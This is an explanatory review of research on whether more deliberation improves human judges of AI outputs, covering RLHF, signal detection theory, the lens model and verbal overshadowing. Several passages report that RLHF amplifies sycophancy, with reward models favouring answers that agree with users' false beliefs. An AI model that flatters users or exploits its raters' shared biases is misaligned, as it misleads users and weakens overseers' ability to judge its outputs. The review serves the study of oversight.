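# When deliberation makes human judges of AI outputs worse rather than better

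## What human judges of AI outputs do and how their accuracy is measured

Human judges of AI outputs, also called raters or annotators, read text generated by an AI system and record a verdict on it. AI companies use these verdicts to train and compare models, and safety researchers hope to use them to supervise systems with more knowledge than the judge. In some experiments, judges reached better verdicts when they thought longer, gave reasons or weighed more criteria, but other experiments, in psychology and on AI answers, found no gain or an actual loss. The results probably differ partly because the experiments used different judging tasks, definitions of thinking and measures of accuracy.

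### Choosing, scoring and checking

When human judgments are used to train a model, the judge usually compares two answers to the same prompt. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the method, describes a common form of the task, in which the judge rates answers A and B on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". A five-point scale allows a tie, while the eight-point scale used in some early projects forces a choice. Developers then often discard the strength of the preference and keep only the winner. Lambert points out that the winner only has to be better than the alternative, so both answers may be wrong.

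A second job is to score one answer at a time. Lambert's example is a scale from 1 to 5 on which a 4 means "correct, clear, and useful". This is a holistic rating, a single number for the whole answer, so it does not record which of the three qualities the judge checked. With a rubric, a written list of criteria, the judge scores each criterion separately. Clicking the thumbs-up button under a chatbot's reply is the crudest way to score a single answer.

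The third job is to check whether an answer is right. In the user study *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), for example, people checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors, using the full source document, a few retrieved passages, or an AI's explanation of whether the source supported the claim. Experimenters know the correct answers in tasks like this, so they can measure how often judges are right. Most evidence about judges' accuracy comes from such tasks, although most training data comes from the first job.

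### What happens to the verdicts

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that human judges, or a model of them, rate highly. Lambert divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow instructions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a reward model, which scores answers to a prompt, giving higher scores to those that judges would tend to prefer. Finally, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person reads most of those answers, but the judges' good and bad habits still influence them through the reward model.

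AI systems now supply much of the feedback that people once gave. The mix of human and AI feedback at the leading companies is not public, but according to Lambert (November 2026), these companies still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage, and the benchmarks used to test models still need people to establish the right answers.

Verdicts are also used to evaluate models. On Arena, a public website, visitors compare answers from two models, and their votes produce a ranking. The ranking reflects whatever influences the voters, including answer length. Li and colleagues (2024), cited in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), found that correcting for length substantially changed the models' order.

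The most demanding use of human judges is in scalable oversight, which Bowman and colleagues (2022) defined as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the skills a task needs. Proposed methods for helping people judge such systems' work correctly include giving the judge an AI assistant or having two AI systems debate in front of the judge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading company using such a protocol in production, so the evidence on these methods is experimental. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, lists as an open problem how to keep oversight reliable when human overseers make systematic errors.

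### Why shared errors are worse than random ones

Suppose each judge is right 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority vote of eleven such judges is right about 92% of the time. If all eleven instead make mistakes on the same answers, because the same confident tone misleads them, the majority is right only 70% of the time, and adding more judges who make the same mistakes would not improve it.

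Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that averaging over many labels weakens the effects of raters' stress if those effects are independent and centre on a stable preference, but does not remove a persistent shift in one direction. That stress shifts preferences in this way is a hypothesis they propose to test. The same statistics apply to any bias that judges share, including one that a rating procedure creates by telling every judge to think in the same way.

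Training can also enlarge a leaning. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of RLHF in which the trained model's probability of giving an answer is

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. A small example shows what this does. Say judges prefer a flattering answer to a candid one 62% of the time. In the standard model of paired choices (Bradley–Terry), that corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.5. If the original model gave the two answers equally often, then at β = 1 the trained model flatters 62% of the time, and at β = 4 it flatters 88% of the time.

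The same researchers looked for such biases in publicly available reward models. For each prompt in which a user stated a false belief, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. The agreeing answers received a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Picking the top-scoring answer from larger batches produced more agreement with the falsehood on those prompts, and less on prompts where the reward favored correction. Because the amplification works in both directions, a small real improvement in the judges could grow too. Similarly, Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), as cited in *Reward Bias Substitution*, found that RLHF greatly magnifies a slight preference for longer answers already present in the human data.

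### Four things that "deliberation" can mean

Deliberation generally means effortful, conscious thought before a verdict. By contrast, a judge makes an intuitive judgment quickly and without stating reasons. But experimenters have used "deliberation" for at least four different activities.

One way to deliberate is to take more time. *Time pressure reduces misinformation discrimination ability but does not alter response bias* reports an experiment in which participants judged whether news headlines were true or false. They classified 72.7% correctly without time pressure and 69.6% with it. This is decent evidence against rushing people, but it doesn't show whether someone who already has enough time would benefit from more.

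Stating reasons is separate from spending more time, since a judge can do it in thirty seconds or in ten minutes. A judge who must write a justification has to put the basis of the verdict into words, and some of that basis may be hard to express.

Deliberation can also mean weighing more cues. A cue is any feature of an output that a judge uses as a sign of its quality, such as detail, length or a confident tone. A rubric with eight criteria leads the judge to consider features they would have overlooked in a quick reading. Whether that helps must depend on how closely the extra features correlate with the quality being judged.

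The fourth activity is gathering new evidence by looking up a source, running the code or questioning the AI. In one of the studies in *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked participants to spend about 20 minutes researching each question online before giving a final verdict. This gives judges information they could not get by thinking about the answer alone.

Real procedures mix these activities, which makes their results hard to generalize. Twenty minutes of research gives judges more time as well as new evidence, and any gain might come entirely from one good web page. Moi and Shanks (2015), in *Can lies be detected unconsciously?*, had some participants think for three minutes about eight videos that they had already watched and could not replay. These participants had more time but no new evidence, and their memory of the videos was fading. Because a result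 about one kind of deliberation may not hold for another, a finding that "deliberation does not help" means little without knowing which kind the judges did.

### Accuracy, agreement and calibration

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match a known correct answer. Agreement is the share of cases in which two judges give the same verdict, and it is much easier to measure because it needs no answer key. The two measures can differ widely. Two judges who are each right 70% of the time, with unrelated errors on yes-or-no questions, agree on only 58% of cases. Two judges who always prefer the longer answer agree every time, however often the longer answer is wrong. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality control by agreement does not remove a bias that raters share. To detect a shared bias, developers need some items whose correct verdict they already know, and *Mapping out the Space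 of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) recommends such a reference set. Questions of taste or helpfulness have no clean answer key, so agreement is often the only measure available.

An accuracy score also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge makes. False acceptance means passing a wrong answer as right. Research on AI-assisted decisions usually calls this overreliance, and calls rejecting good advice underreliance. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. In the most successful condition, where the AI explained its answers, participants scored higher than the model alone. They agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers but corrected only 47.5% of its wrong ones.

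Judges are well calibrated if their confidence matches how often answers turn out to be right. For example, of the answers they consider 80% likely to be right, about 80% are right. The Brier score measures the quality of these probabilities by averaging the squared difference between each probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. A judge who says 80% scores 0.04 if the answer is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, while a judge who says 99% scores 0.0001 if it is right and 0.98 if it is wrong.

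A judge can get a good Brier score without being able to tell good answers from bad. Someone who says "75%" about every answer in a set where 75% are right is perfectly calibrated and gets a respectable score of 0.19, but has not distinguished the right answers from the wrong ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) notes that the Brier score breaks down into several components, but sensitivity and bias are not among them. Something like this happened in the first study by Recchia and colleagues. Participants who saw no opposing arguments had better Brier scores than those who saw the case for both answers, although the two groups' accuracy did not reliably differ (69% and 73%). The first group had deferred more confidently to a model that was usually right.

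### Sensitivity and response bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for tasks such as spotting a faint signal in noise, separates two things that accuracy runs together. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is how well a judge tells good outputs from bad ones. Response bias, written c, is the judge's general leaning towards accepting or rejecting, whatever the output. Let H be the share of right answers that the judge accepts and F the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts. Then

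d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means no ability to discriminate. A negative c means a lean towards accepting, and a positive c a lean towards rejecting. Shares of exactly 0 or 1 would give infinite values, so researchers nudge them inwards; Moi and Shanks add half a case to each count and one to each total.

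Take a quick judge who accepts 90% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, and a slower judge who accepts 70% and 31%.

| | Quick judge | Slower judge | Accept everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (H) | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 60% | 31% | 100% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.0 | about 1.0 | 0 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.77 | −0.01 | extreme acceptance |
| Accuracy if half the answers are right | 65% | 69.5% | 50% |
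| Accuracy if three quarters are right | 77.5% | about 70% | 75% |

The slower judge is more cautious about accepting answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. When half of the AI's answers are right, the extra caution raises accuracy by four and a half percentage points. When three quarters are right, it lowers accuracy by almost eight points, leaving the slower judge less accurate than someone who accepts every answer. The two judges are equally accurate when about 59% of the answers are right. A researcher who reports only accuracy could therefore conclude from the same two people that slowing down helps or that it harms, depending on the share of right answers in the experiment.

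The more often a model is right, the less a judge of a given skill can improve on accepting every answer, which is a problem for overseeing strong models. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a judge with a d′ of about 1.0 and the ideal degree of caution reaches about 78% accuracy when 75% of the answers are right, three points above accepting them all. When 90% of the answers are right, the advantage shrinks to a fraction of a point. It is therefore not very surprising that participants in the first study by Recchia and colleagues, who checked a model that was right 75% of the time, ended at 71%.

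Accuracy counts every mistake as equally bad, which may be the wrong weighting. Out of 1,000 answers, 750 of them right, the quick judge accepts 150 wrong answers and rejects 75 right ones, while the slower judge accepts about 78 wrong answers and rejects 225 right ones. If accepting a wrong answer teaches a model to mislead people, the slower judge may be the better choice.

Such shifts in caution do occur. In the first of two lie-detection experiments by Moi and Shanks, people who judged at once leaned clearly towards "truth" (c = −0.31), while those who first deliberated for three minutes hardly leaned at all (−0.03), and d′ did not reliably differ. The shift did not recur in the second experiment, and Moi and Shanks regard it as an anomaly. Better evidence comes from Bad News, an online game meant to train people to spot misinformation. In a re-analysis described in *Re-examining the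 bad news game*, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that in all but two cases the game had made players more sceptical without making them better at telling true news from false.

Claims about overreliance need the same check. *Is That Clear?* (2026), reviewing earlier work on AI advice, reports that interventions which encourage deliberation can reduce overreliance. This could happen because people learned to see the errors or because they accepted less of everything. Telling which requires measuring the share of correct answers they still accepted.

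## Theories of how more thinking could lower accuracy

More thinking can make a judge of AI outputs less accurate by changing the evidence the judge has, the weight the judge gives each part of it, or how consistently the judge applies the same standard. The lens model, a psychological account of judgment, represents each of these with a number and shows how they combine to determine accuracy.

### The lens model

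Fritz Heider first proposed the lens analogy, and his colleague Egon Brunswik developed it to study visual perception (Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues, *Brunswik's Lens Model*, 2025). People cannot perceive an object's distance directly, so they infer it from cues such as the size of its image on the retina. Similarly, someone judging an AI's medical answer usually can't see whether it is correct, so they infer its quality from how detailed it is, whether its claims fit together and how confident it sounds.

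In the model, each cue has a validity, which is how closely it correlates with true quality, and some degree of influence on the judge's verdicts. Judges are accurate when the cues that influence them most are also the most valid. Researchers measure this accuracy as the correlation, r, between true quality and the judge's scores over many cases. Scoring every answer two points too high does not change r.

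In 1955, Kenneth Hammond applied the model outside perception, to ten clinicians' estimates of the IQs of 78 patients from a Rorschach inkblot test. *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making* (Dhami and Mumpower, 2018) reports a median correlation of 0.47 between the estimates and the patients' IQ scores. The best weighted combination of the four most valid cues reached 0.479, so the typical clinician had almost nothing to gain from weighing those four cues more carefully. When the clinicians could also read a record of what the patients had said during the test, the median rose to 0.64.

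Hammond and his collaborators turned the model into an equation in 1964, and Tucker simplified it the same year:

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²)

To estimate the terms, a researcher fits two linear regressions using the same cues, one to predict true quality and one to predict the judge's scores.

- Re is the correlation between true quality and the best weighted sum of the cues. It measures how much the cues could reveal to a perfect user of them.
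- Rs is the correlation between the judge's scores and the weighted sum that best describes those scores. It measures consistency.
- G is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It is high when the judge weights the cues much as an ideal judge would.
- C is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It picks up valid cues that the researcher left out, and patterns that a weighted sum cannot capture.

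The equation has two parts because true quality and the judge's scores each split into a part that the cues predict and a remainder. The predicted parts have relative sizes Re and Rs and a correlation of G. The remainders have relative sizes √(1−Re²) and √(1−Rs²) and a correlation of C. Neither remainder correlates with either predicted part, so the overall correlation is G·Re·Rs + C·√(1−Re²)·√(1−Rs²).

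*Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007), a meta-analysis covering 259 judgment tasks, found an average correlation of 0.55 between judgments and outcomes (r). Linear models based on the available cues predicted the outcomes with an average correlation of 0.79 (Re) and the judgments with one of 0.80 (Rs), and the two models' predictions correlated at 0.81 (G). The correlation between the parts of the outcomes and judgments that these models left unexplained (C) averaged only 0.05. If C is zero, r cannot exceed Re, however hard the judge thinks. A smaller review, *A Meta-Analysis of Judgment Achievement as Defined by the Lens Model Equation*, put average r at 0.42, with 0.22 for studies in psychology and 0.58 in some other professions.

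### A worked example

One example is a judge with C = 0 and Rs = 0.9 who has only weak cues. The last column of the table converts the correlation into the share of pairs in which the judge picks the better option, using a method from Hogarth and Karelaia (2006), *On heuristic and linear models of judgment*. For bell-shaped distributions, that share is ½ + arcsin(r)/π, where r is the correlation.

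| | Re | G | r | Better answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak cues, good weighting | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.24 | 58% |
| Reflection distorts the weighting | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 54% |
| Judge obtains better evidence | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 69% |

Distorted weighting costs this judge about half of a small advantage over guessing, while better evidence more than doubles it.

Reflection may do more harm by leading judges to use irrelevant cues than by leading them to misjudge the importance of good ones. Suppose quality depends on two unrelated cues, and the first deserves three times the weight of the second. A judge who weights them equally still has a G of 0.89. To bring G down to 0.5, the judge would have to put about five times as much weight on the worse cue as on the better one, and a few minutes' thought seems unlikely to cause so large an error. But if the judge adds four irrelevant cues to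 the two good ones and weights all six equally, G falls to 0.52.

Karelaia and Hogarth's data also support this. Average G was 0.88 in tasks with two or three cues and 0.71 in tasks with more. If judges were equally consistent in both, the extra cues would have to raise Re by about a quarter to offset the lower G. These averages come from different studies, not from the same judges using short and long lists, so the number of cues may not fully explain the difference.

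Deliberation can improve accuracy by making a judge more consistent. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study by Goldberg in which 29 clinicians diagnosed patients from personality-test profiles. Goldberg fitted a regression to each clinician's diagnoses and used it to diagnose new cases. The regressions were almost always more accurate than the clinicians, apparently because they applied each clinician's own weights consistently. A rubric might help a judge in the same way. Raising consistency (Rs) from 0.9 to 1.0 would offset a fall in G from 0.9 to 0.81.

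It is less clear whether free reflection makes people more consistent. In Brehmer's experiments, which Dhami and Mumpower review, judges grew less consistent when the cues were poor predictors, perhaps because they kept revising their approach in response to noisy feedback. Across the tasks in the meta-analysis, however, judges' consistency (Rs) was almost unrelated to how predictable the task was (Re).

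Hogarth and Karelaia show that a judge does better by relying on one cue than by weighing them all whenever that cue's validity exceeds G·Re·Rs. For the judge with distorted weighting, any cue with a validity above 0.14 would be enough, but the judge has to know which cue to use.

### Reasons that are easy to state

A judge who must give a reason will find it easier to write "It cites no sources" than to explain a vague sense that the third paragraph doesn't follow from the second. If the judge then bases the verdict on the written reason, features that are easy to name gain weight, whether or not they correlate with quality. In the lens model, G (how closely the judge's weighting of cues matches the weighting that best predicts quality) falls, while Re (how well the cues can predict quality) doesn't change.

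People are poor at describing how they make judgments. The clinicians in the IQ study could not say accurately how much weight they had given each cue. Reilly and Doherty later found, in work also described by Dhami and Mumpower, that people could often recognise their own weighting when they saw it among other people's. People therefore seem to know more about their judgments than they can easily put into words.

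Kahneman and Klein describe nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but at first could not explain how. Interviewers took them through specific incidents and identified a range of cues. Some had not yet appeared in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The findings became a training program for new nurses. So people can sometimes state cues that are hard to put into words, but simply asking for reasons may be a bad way to draw them out.

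*Deliberation versus intuition* (2012) proposes a related mechanism, in which deliberation shifts attention from the whole to local details. In its first study, people judged the quality of modern paintings more accurately by intuition than after reasoning. Two further studies linked accuracy to whether people attended to the whole or to details, and one of these manipulated their focus. A fourth study extended the account to poems. The theory may fit art better than factual answers, because a factual answer can be wrong due to a single date, which a judge who attends to detail is more likely to catch.

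### Justifying a first impression

A judge may also use the extra time to build a case for a verdict they have already reached. This resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to favor evidence for what one already believes. *Fake news, fast and slow* (Bago, Rand and Pennycook, 2020) describes a political version, in which people deliberate to protect their identities and defend their existing beliefs. The main evidence for this version is correlational. Kahan and colleagues found that highly numerate people were more likely to be polarized over climate change and gun control, as one would expect if skilled reasoners are better at defending their side.

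Deliberation can also go wrong when people have no motive to reach a particular answer, because they reason from whatever comes to mind. Kahneman and Klein illustrate this with anchoring, the pull of an earlier number on a later estimate. People asked whether the average German car costs more or less than $100,000 think of Mercedes and BMWs, while people asked about $30,000 think of Volkswagens. The two groups' estimates of the average price can then differ by as much as $35,000. Working out an average takes deliberate effort, but the examples come to mind automatically, and people confidently deny that the first question affected them.

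A judge usually reads an AI's answer before thinking about the problem. If the answer supplies most of what then comes to mind, the judge may spend the extra time checking the answer against ideas that came from it, and would still grow more confident. Kahneman and Klein note that people's confidence often depends on how consistent their information is, not on how good it is, so weak, repetitive evidence can make a judge very confident.

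### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuition, while Klein had studied experts such as fireground commanders, who often act well on the first option that occurs to them. They expected to disagree when they wrote their joint paper, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition is a form of recognition, which requires a setting with valid cues and an adequate opportunity to learn them through practice with good feedback.

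Chess meets both conditions. Masters are thought to recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns, which lets them see a good move without calculating every alternative. Long-term political forecasting fails the first condition. In Tetlock's research, highly educated experts forecast no better than untrained newspaper readers. Skill can also vary within one job. Auditors may be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud.

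Bad feedback may be worse than none. Hogarth calls settings where people learn the wrong lesson "wicked" environments. The standard example is an early 20th-century physician who had intuitions about which patients would develop typhoid and checked them by feeling the patients' tongues. He did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

Many people who rate AI outputs probably don't meet the second condition. A programmer who judges AI-written code and then sees whether it passes its tests gets fast, accurate feedback, but someone who compares essays on unfamiliar subjects may never learn which was more accurate. If the only feedback is whether other raters agreed, the rater can become very good at predicting other raters. Past experience may also mislead raters, because clear, confident prose may once have been a fair sign that the writer knew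 the subject, but a language model can produce it whether or not its claims are right.

There are better ways to train judges than telling them the right answer after each case. In a 1965 experiment by Todd and Hammond, people learned more when they saw both how they were weighting the cues and how valid each cue was. Karelaia and Hogarth likewise found that information about the task was the most effective feedback.

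Deliberation will not necessarily help a judge whose intuition is untrained. If the available cues are only weakly related to quality, quick and slow verdicts will both be poor. Judges also cannot tell by introspection whether their intuition is skilled, since a baseless intuition can feel just as compelling.

### Matching the thinking to the task

Hammond's cognitive continuum theory puts intuition and analysis at two ends of a scale, with most thinking in between. It places tasks on the same scale and predicts that people do best when their thinking fits the task. Intuition suits tasks with many overlapping cues, seen all at once, and no known rule for combining them, while analysis suits tasks with a few measured cues and an accepted formula. Unconscious thought theory makes the bolder claim that people handle complex choices better after a period of distraction than after conscious thought.

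Hammond, Hamm and colleagues tested the continuum theory in *The Relative Efficacy of Intuitive and Analytical Cognition* (1984), a technical report on a study later published in a journal as *Direct comparison of the efficacy of intuitive and analytical cognition* (1987). Twenty-one highway engineers judged 40 stretches of Colorado road for beauty, safety and traffic capacity. They used film strips, meant to encourage intuition, and bar graphs, meant to encourage a mixture of intuition and analysis. For the analytical version, they wrote a formula for each quality. The researchers compared the results with ratings by 91 citizens, seven years of accident records and the standard capacity manual.

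Some engineers did better with films or graphs than with their own formula. This was true of 11 of 20 engineers on capacity, 11 of 21 on safety and 3 of 21 on beauty. These counts are less favorable to intuition than they look. If all three methods were equally good, at least one of the other two would beat the formula about two thirds of the time, and that happened less often on every task.

The formulas produced the worst failures. One engineer gave some minor cues a weight of .8 instead of the intended .08, and the resulting safety scores barely correlated with accident rates (0.07). Another added an extra minus sign, which gave a correlation of −0.57 on capacity. After the researchers corrected that and a smaller slip, the formula's correlation rose to 0.88, and the engineer went from worst to best on the task. A single mistake can badly distort the result of a precise analysis, and a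 rating procedure that combines eight scores into a total could fail in the same way.

The evidence for matching the style of thinking to the task was weak. An engineer's accuracy tended to be higher when the two fitted, but formulas had their clearest advantage on beauty, supposedly the most intuitive of the three tasks. The engineers had no theory of what makes a road beautiful, so most just added up the features. The citizens' ratings followed a similar sum, and the formulas applied it consistently, giving them a high Rs. Practice may also have helped, because every engineer wrote the formulas last. The "intuitive" condition was not especially quick either, since engineers spent about 64 seconds on each film strip and 19 on each bar graph.

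### The case for reflection

All these accounts conflict with the view that reflection usually helps. Psychologists including Kahneman, Jonathan Evans and Keith Stanovich developed dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking (System 1) from slow, effortful thinking (System 2). System 1 produces an answer, which System 2 can check and replace. On this view, mistakes mostly happen because people don't bother to check.

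In the best-known illustration, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, most people think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. According to Kahneman and Klein, about half of students at MIT, Princeton and Harvard get it wrong, as do up to 90% at somewhat less selective universities, though checking the answer takes seconds.

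In the lens model, a check like this adds a new and very good cue, whether the sum works out, and so raises Re without any outside research. Whether thinking can add cues in this way may be the main point dividing the two camps. It can when the answer contains what the judge needs to test it, as a calculation or a proof does. But if the answer is only a claim about a drug's side effects, a judge without medical knowledge has nothing to calculate, and further thought can only reweight the existing cues.

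Bago and colleagues tested the corrective view against the justification account. In their main experiment, about 1,000 people judged whether political headlines were accurate. One group gave a first verdict within seven seconds while remembering a pattern of dots, then reconsidered without a time limit. After reconsidering, they believed fewer false headlines and about as many true ones. This held whether or not a headline suited their politics, and the partisan gap did not grow. These results are evidence against the idea that deliberation mainly serves to defend one's side, at least for headlines. Like other time-pressure results, though, they suggest that rushing judges is harmful but leave open whether more time would help judges who are not rushed.

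For headlines that were politically neutral or went against their politics, people who first had to answer quickly also gave less accurate final answers than people who answered only once, in their own time. Asking raters for a gut reaction before a considered score may therefore make the considered score less accurate.

Research by Wim De Neys and colleagues also complicates the corrective view. Using the same two-answer method on reasoning problems, they found that many people who ended with the correct answer had already given it as their first answer, under pressure. Those people had no error for System 2 to correct. Bago and colleagues found a similar pattern with headlines. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were already better than others in their first, hurried judgments, although their advantage grew when they had time. Extra time should therefore help most when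 a judge is tempted by a wrong answer but is able to see that it is wrong.

### Predictions to test

| Account | Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Easily stated reasons | Writing reasons lowers accuracy when the best cues are hard to describe | Written reasons do no harm on such tasks |
| Justifying a first impression | After a wrong first verdict, thinking raises confidence but rarely changes the verdict | Judges reverse wrong verdicts more often than right ones |
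| Conditions for skilled intuition | Quick verdicts are reliable only after practice with valid cues and good feedback | Judges without such practice do equally well at speed |
| Matching thinking to task | Analysis wins where a known rule exists, intuition where many cues overlap | The same way of thinking wins on both |
| Reflection corrects errors | With more time, judges accept fewer wrong answers and just as many right ones | They accept fewer of both |

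## Experiments in which people describe or explain before they judge

The idea that putting something into words can spoil a later judgment comes largely from research on eyewitnesses. Schooler and Engstler-Schooler (1990), in *Verbal overshadowing of visual memories*, showed people a 44-second video of a staged bank robbery. Twenty minutes later, some spent five minutes writing a description of the robber's face, while others listed US states and capitals. Everyone then tried to pick out the robber from eight photographs, with the option of saying he wasn't there. Of those who had listed capitals, 64% picked the right man, compared with 39% of those who had described him.

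Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing. It is surprising because trying to remember something usually makes it easier to remember later. It could matter to police, who routinely ask witnesses for descriptions.

### The replications

Later experiments often found smaller effects, and some found none. *A meta-analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect in face identification* (Meissner and Brigham, 2001) combined 29 comparisons covering 2,018 participants and found a small but statistically significant harm. *Why do words hurt?* (Chin and Schooler, 2008) gives the size of this harm as 0.12 on a scale close to a correlation, roughly the difference between 56% and 44% of people picking the right man.

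Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, then repeated the experiment across many laboratories, using a preregistered procedure. Schooler (2014), in *Turning the Lens*, recounts how a mistake in the protocol made the project more informative. Participants described the robber straight after the video and then waited 20 minutes for the lineup, whereas in the original experiment the wait came before the description. Schooler had checked the protocol without noticing the mistake. When it came to light, the team agreed, before analysing any results, to run a second round with the original order.

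When people described the robber immediately, they were 4 percentage points less likely to pick him than people who gave no description (31 replications, 95% confidence interval 1 to 7 points). In ten of those replications, people who gave a description did better. When people described him after 20 minutes, just before the lineup, the gap was 16 points (22 replications, interval 12 to 20). The effect is real, but the original estimate of 25 points was probably too high, and most of the harm disappears if the description comes early.

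### Why the delay might matter

A late description comes both longer after the video and closer to the lineup. Either difference between the two rounds could explain the larger effect, and each would suggest a different cause.

If the harm depends on how soon the lineup follows the description, the cause may be a temporary way of thinking. People recognise a face mostly as a whole, but they have to describe it feature by feature, and they may still be thinking about features when the photographs appear. Chin and Schooler review several experiments that fit this account. Finger and Pezdek found that a delay between description and lineup weakened the harm, and Finger later found that listening to music or working on a maze did too. Macrae and Lewis used the robbery video but replaced the description with a task that showed people large letters made up of small ones. People who had to report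 the small letters were then worse than a control group at identifying the robber, and people who reported the large letters were better. In another experiment, describing a car made people worse at recognising a face, which is hard to explain by the content of the description.

The other possibility is that people forget. After 20 minutes they may remember little more than a white man with brown hair, write that down, and then look for a face that fits it. Wilson, Seale-Carlisle and Mickes, in *The Effects of Verbal Descriptions on Performance in Lineups and Showups*, found that early descriptions contained somewhat more words for distinguishing features, such as the chin or wavy hair. They then gave the descriptions to 128 people who had not seen the video. About nine of those who read an early description (14%) picked out the robber, compared with about two of those who read a late one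 (3%). Random guessing would give about 13%, so even the early descriptions were of little use. Chin and Schooler add that many studies found no link between the quality of a description and how well its writer later recognised the face.

### Poorer memory or greater caution

Every lineup in the 1990 study and the replications contained the robber, so anyone who answered "not there" was wrong. Describing a face might make people worse at recognising it, or it might only make them more reluctant to choose. Mickes and Wixted, in *On the applied implications of the “Verbal Overshadowing Effect”*, explain that lineups that always contain the robber cannot distinguish between these two effects. They also found that people in the replications who wrote their descriptions early picked a wrong man less often than the control group, which suggests caution, while those who wrote them late did so about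 as often as the control group.

In 2004, Clare and Lewandowsky had already tried lineups without the robber. When he was present, 80% of the control group picked him, compared with 63% of the people who had first described his face. When he was absent, 23% of the control group rejected the lineup, compared with 52% of the describers. An experimenter who used only lineups without the robber would have concluded that describing a face improves recognition. Mickes and Wixted calculated that the describers' identifications were also slightly more trustworthy, because people who are less willing to pick someone make fewer false accusations.

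Wilson and colleagues then ran four experiments with the original video. Two used lineups of six photographs, and two used a single photograph that the witness accepted or rejected. The robber was sometimes among the photographs shown and sometimes not. Each pair of percentages in the table gives the control group first and the describers second.

| Test | Description written | Picked the robber when present | Picked an innocent suspect when absent | Describers' ability to tell them apart |
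|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lineup | At once | 49%, 52% | 11%, 9% | No reliable difference |
| Lineup | After 20 minutes | 62%, 38% | 9%, 7% | Worse |
| Single photo | At once | 65%, 57% | 29%, 18% | No reliable difference |
| Single photo | After 20 minutes | 68%, 43% | 25%, 17% | Worse |

People who wrote a description were more cautious in all four experiments, but only those who wrote it late were worse at telling the robber from an innocent man. For the single photographs, calculated sensitivity (d′) was about 1.1 without a description and 0.8 after a late one.

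Smith and Flowe (2015), in *ROC analysis of the verbal overshadowing effect*, also found lower sensitivity in people who described the robber freely than in people who gave no description. But among young and older adults, describing after the same 20-minute delay has also made people more cautious without a detectable loss of sensitivity. Results also conflict in experiments that force people to choose a face, which rules out caution as an explanation. Clare and Lewandowsky found no harm from describing under those conditions, but two earlier studies did. Greater caution is therefore well established, and a real loss of sensitivity after a late description is likely but not settled.

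Confidence remained a useful indicator of accuracy throughout. In the lineup experiment with the late description, people who were highly confident in their identification of a suspect were right 91% of the time if they had described the robber and 95% of the time if they had not. The difference was not statistically significant.

### Giving reasons for a preference

A rater who justifies a score explains an evaluation, whereas a witness describes what a face looked like. The best-known experiments on explaining are by Schooler and Timothy Wilson (not the Wilson cited earlier). In the first study in *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated five strawberry jams chosen to cover a range of quality, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of trained experts. Before rating the jams, some students wrote down why they liked or disliked each one, while the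 others wrote about their reasons for choosing a university major.

The ratings of students who had not analysed the jams correlated with the experts' at 0.55, compared with 0.11 for students who had. By the conversion used for the lens model, these correlations correspond to agreeing with the experts on roughly 69% and 54% of pairs, and the lower figure is barely better than guessing.

In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses, and the standard was again expert opinion. One group analysed their reasons. Another evaluated every attribute of every course, which is closer to filling in a rubric. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than a control group's did.

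Wilson and Schooler think the two exercises harmed judgment in different ways. Analysing reasons drew attention to poor criteria, as the account of easily stated reasons predicts. A student can easily write that a jam is chunky, and may then give chunkiness more weight than they did when tasting it.

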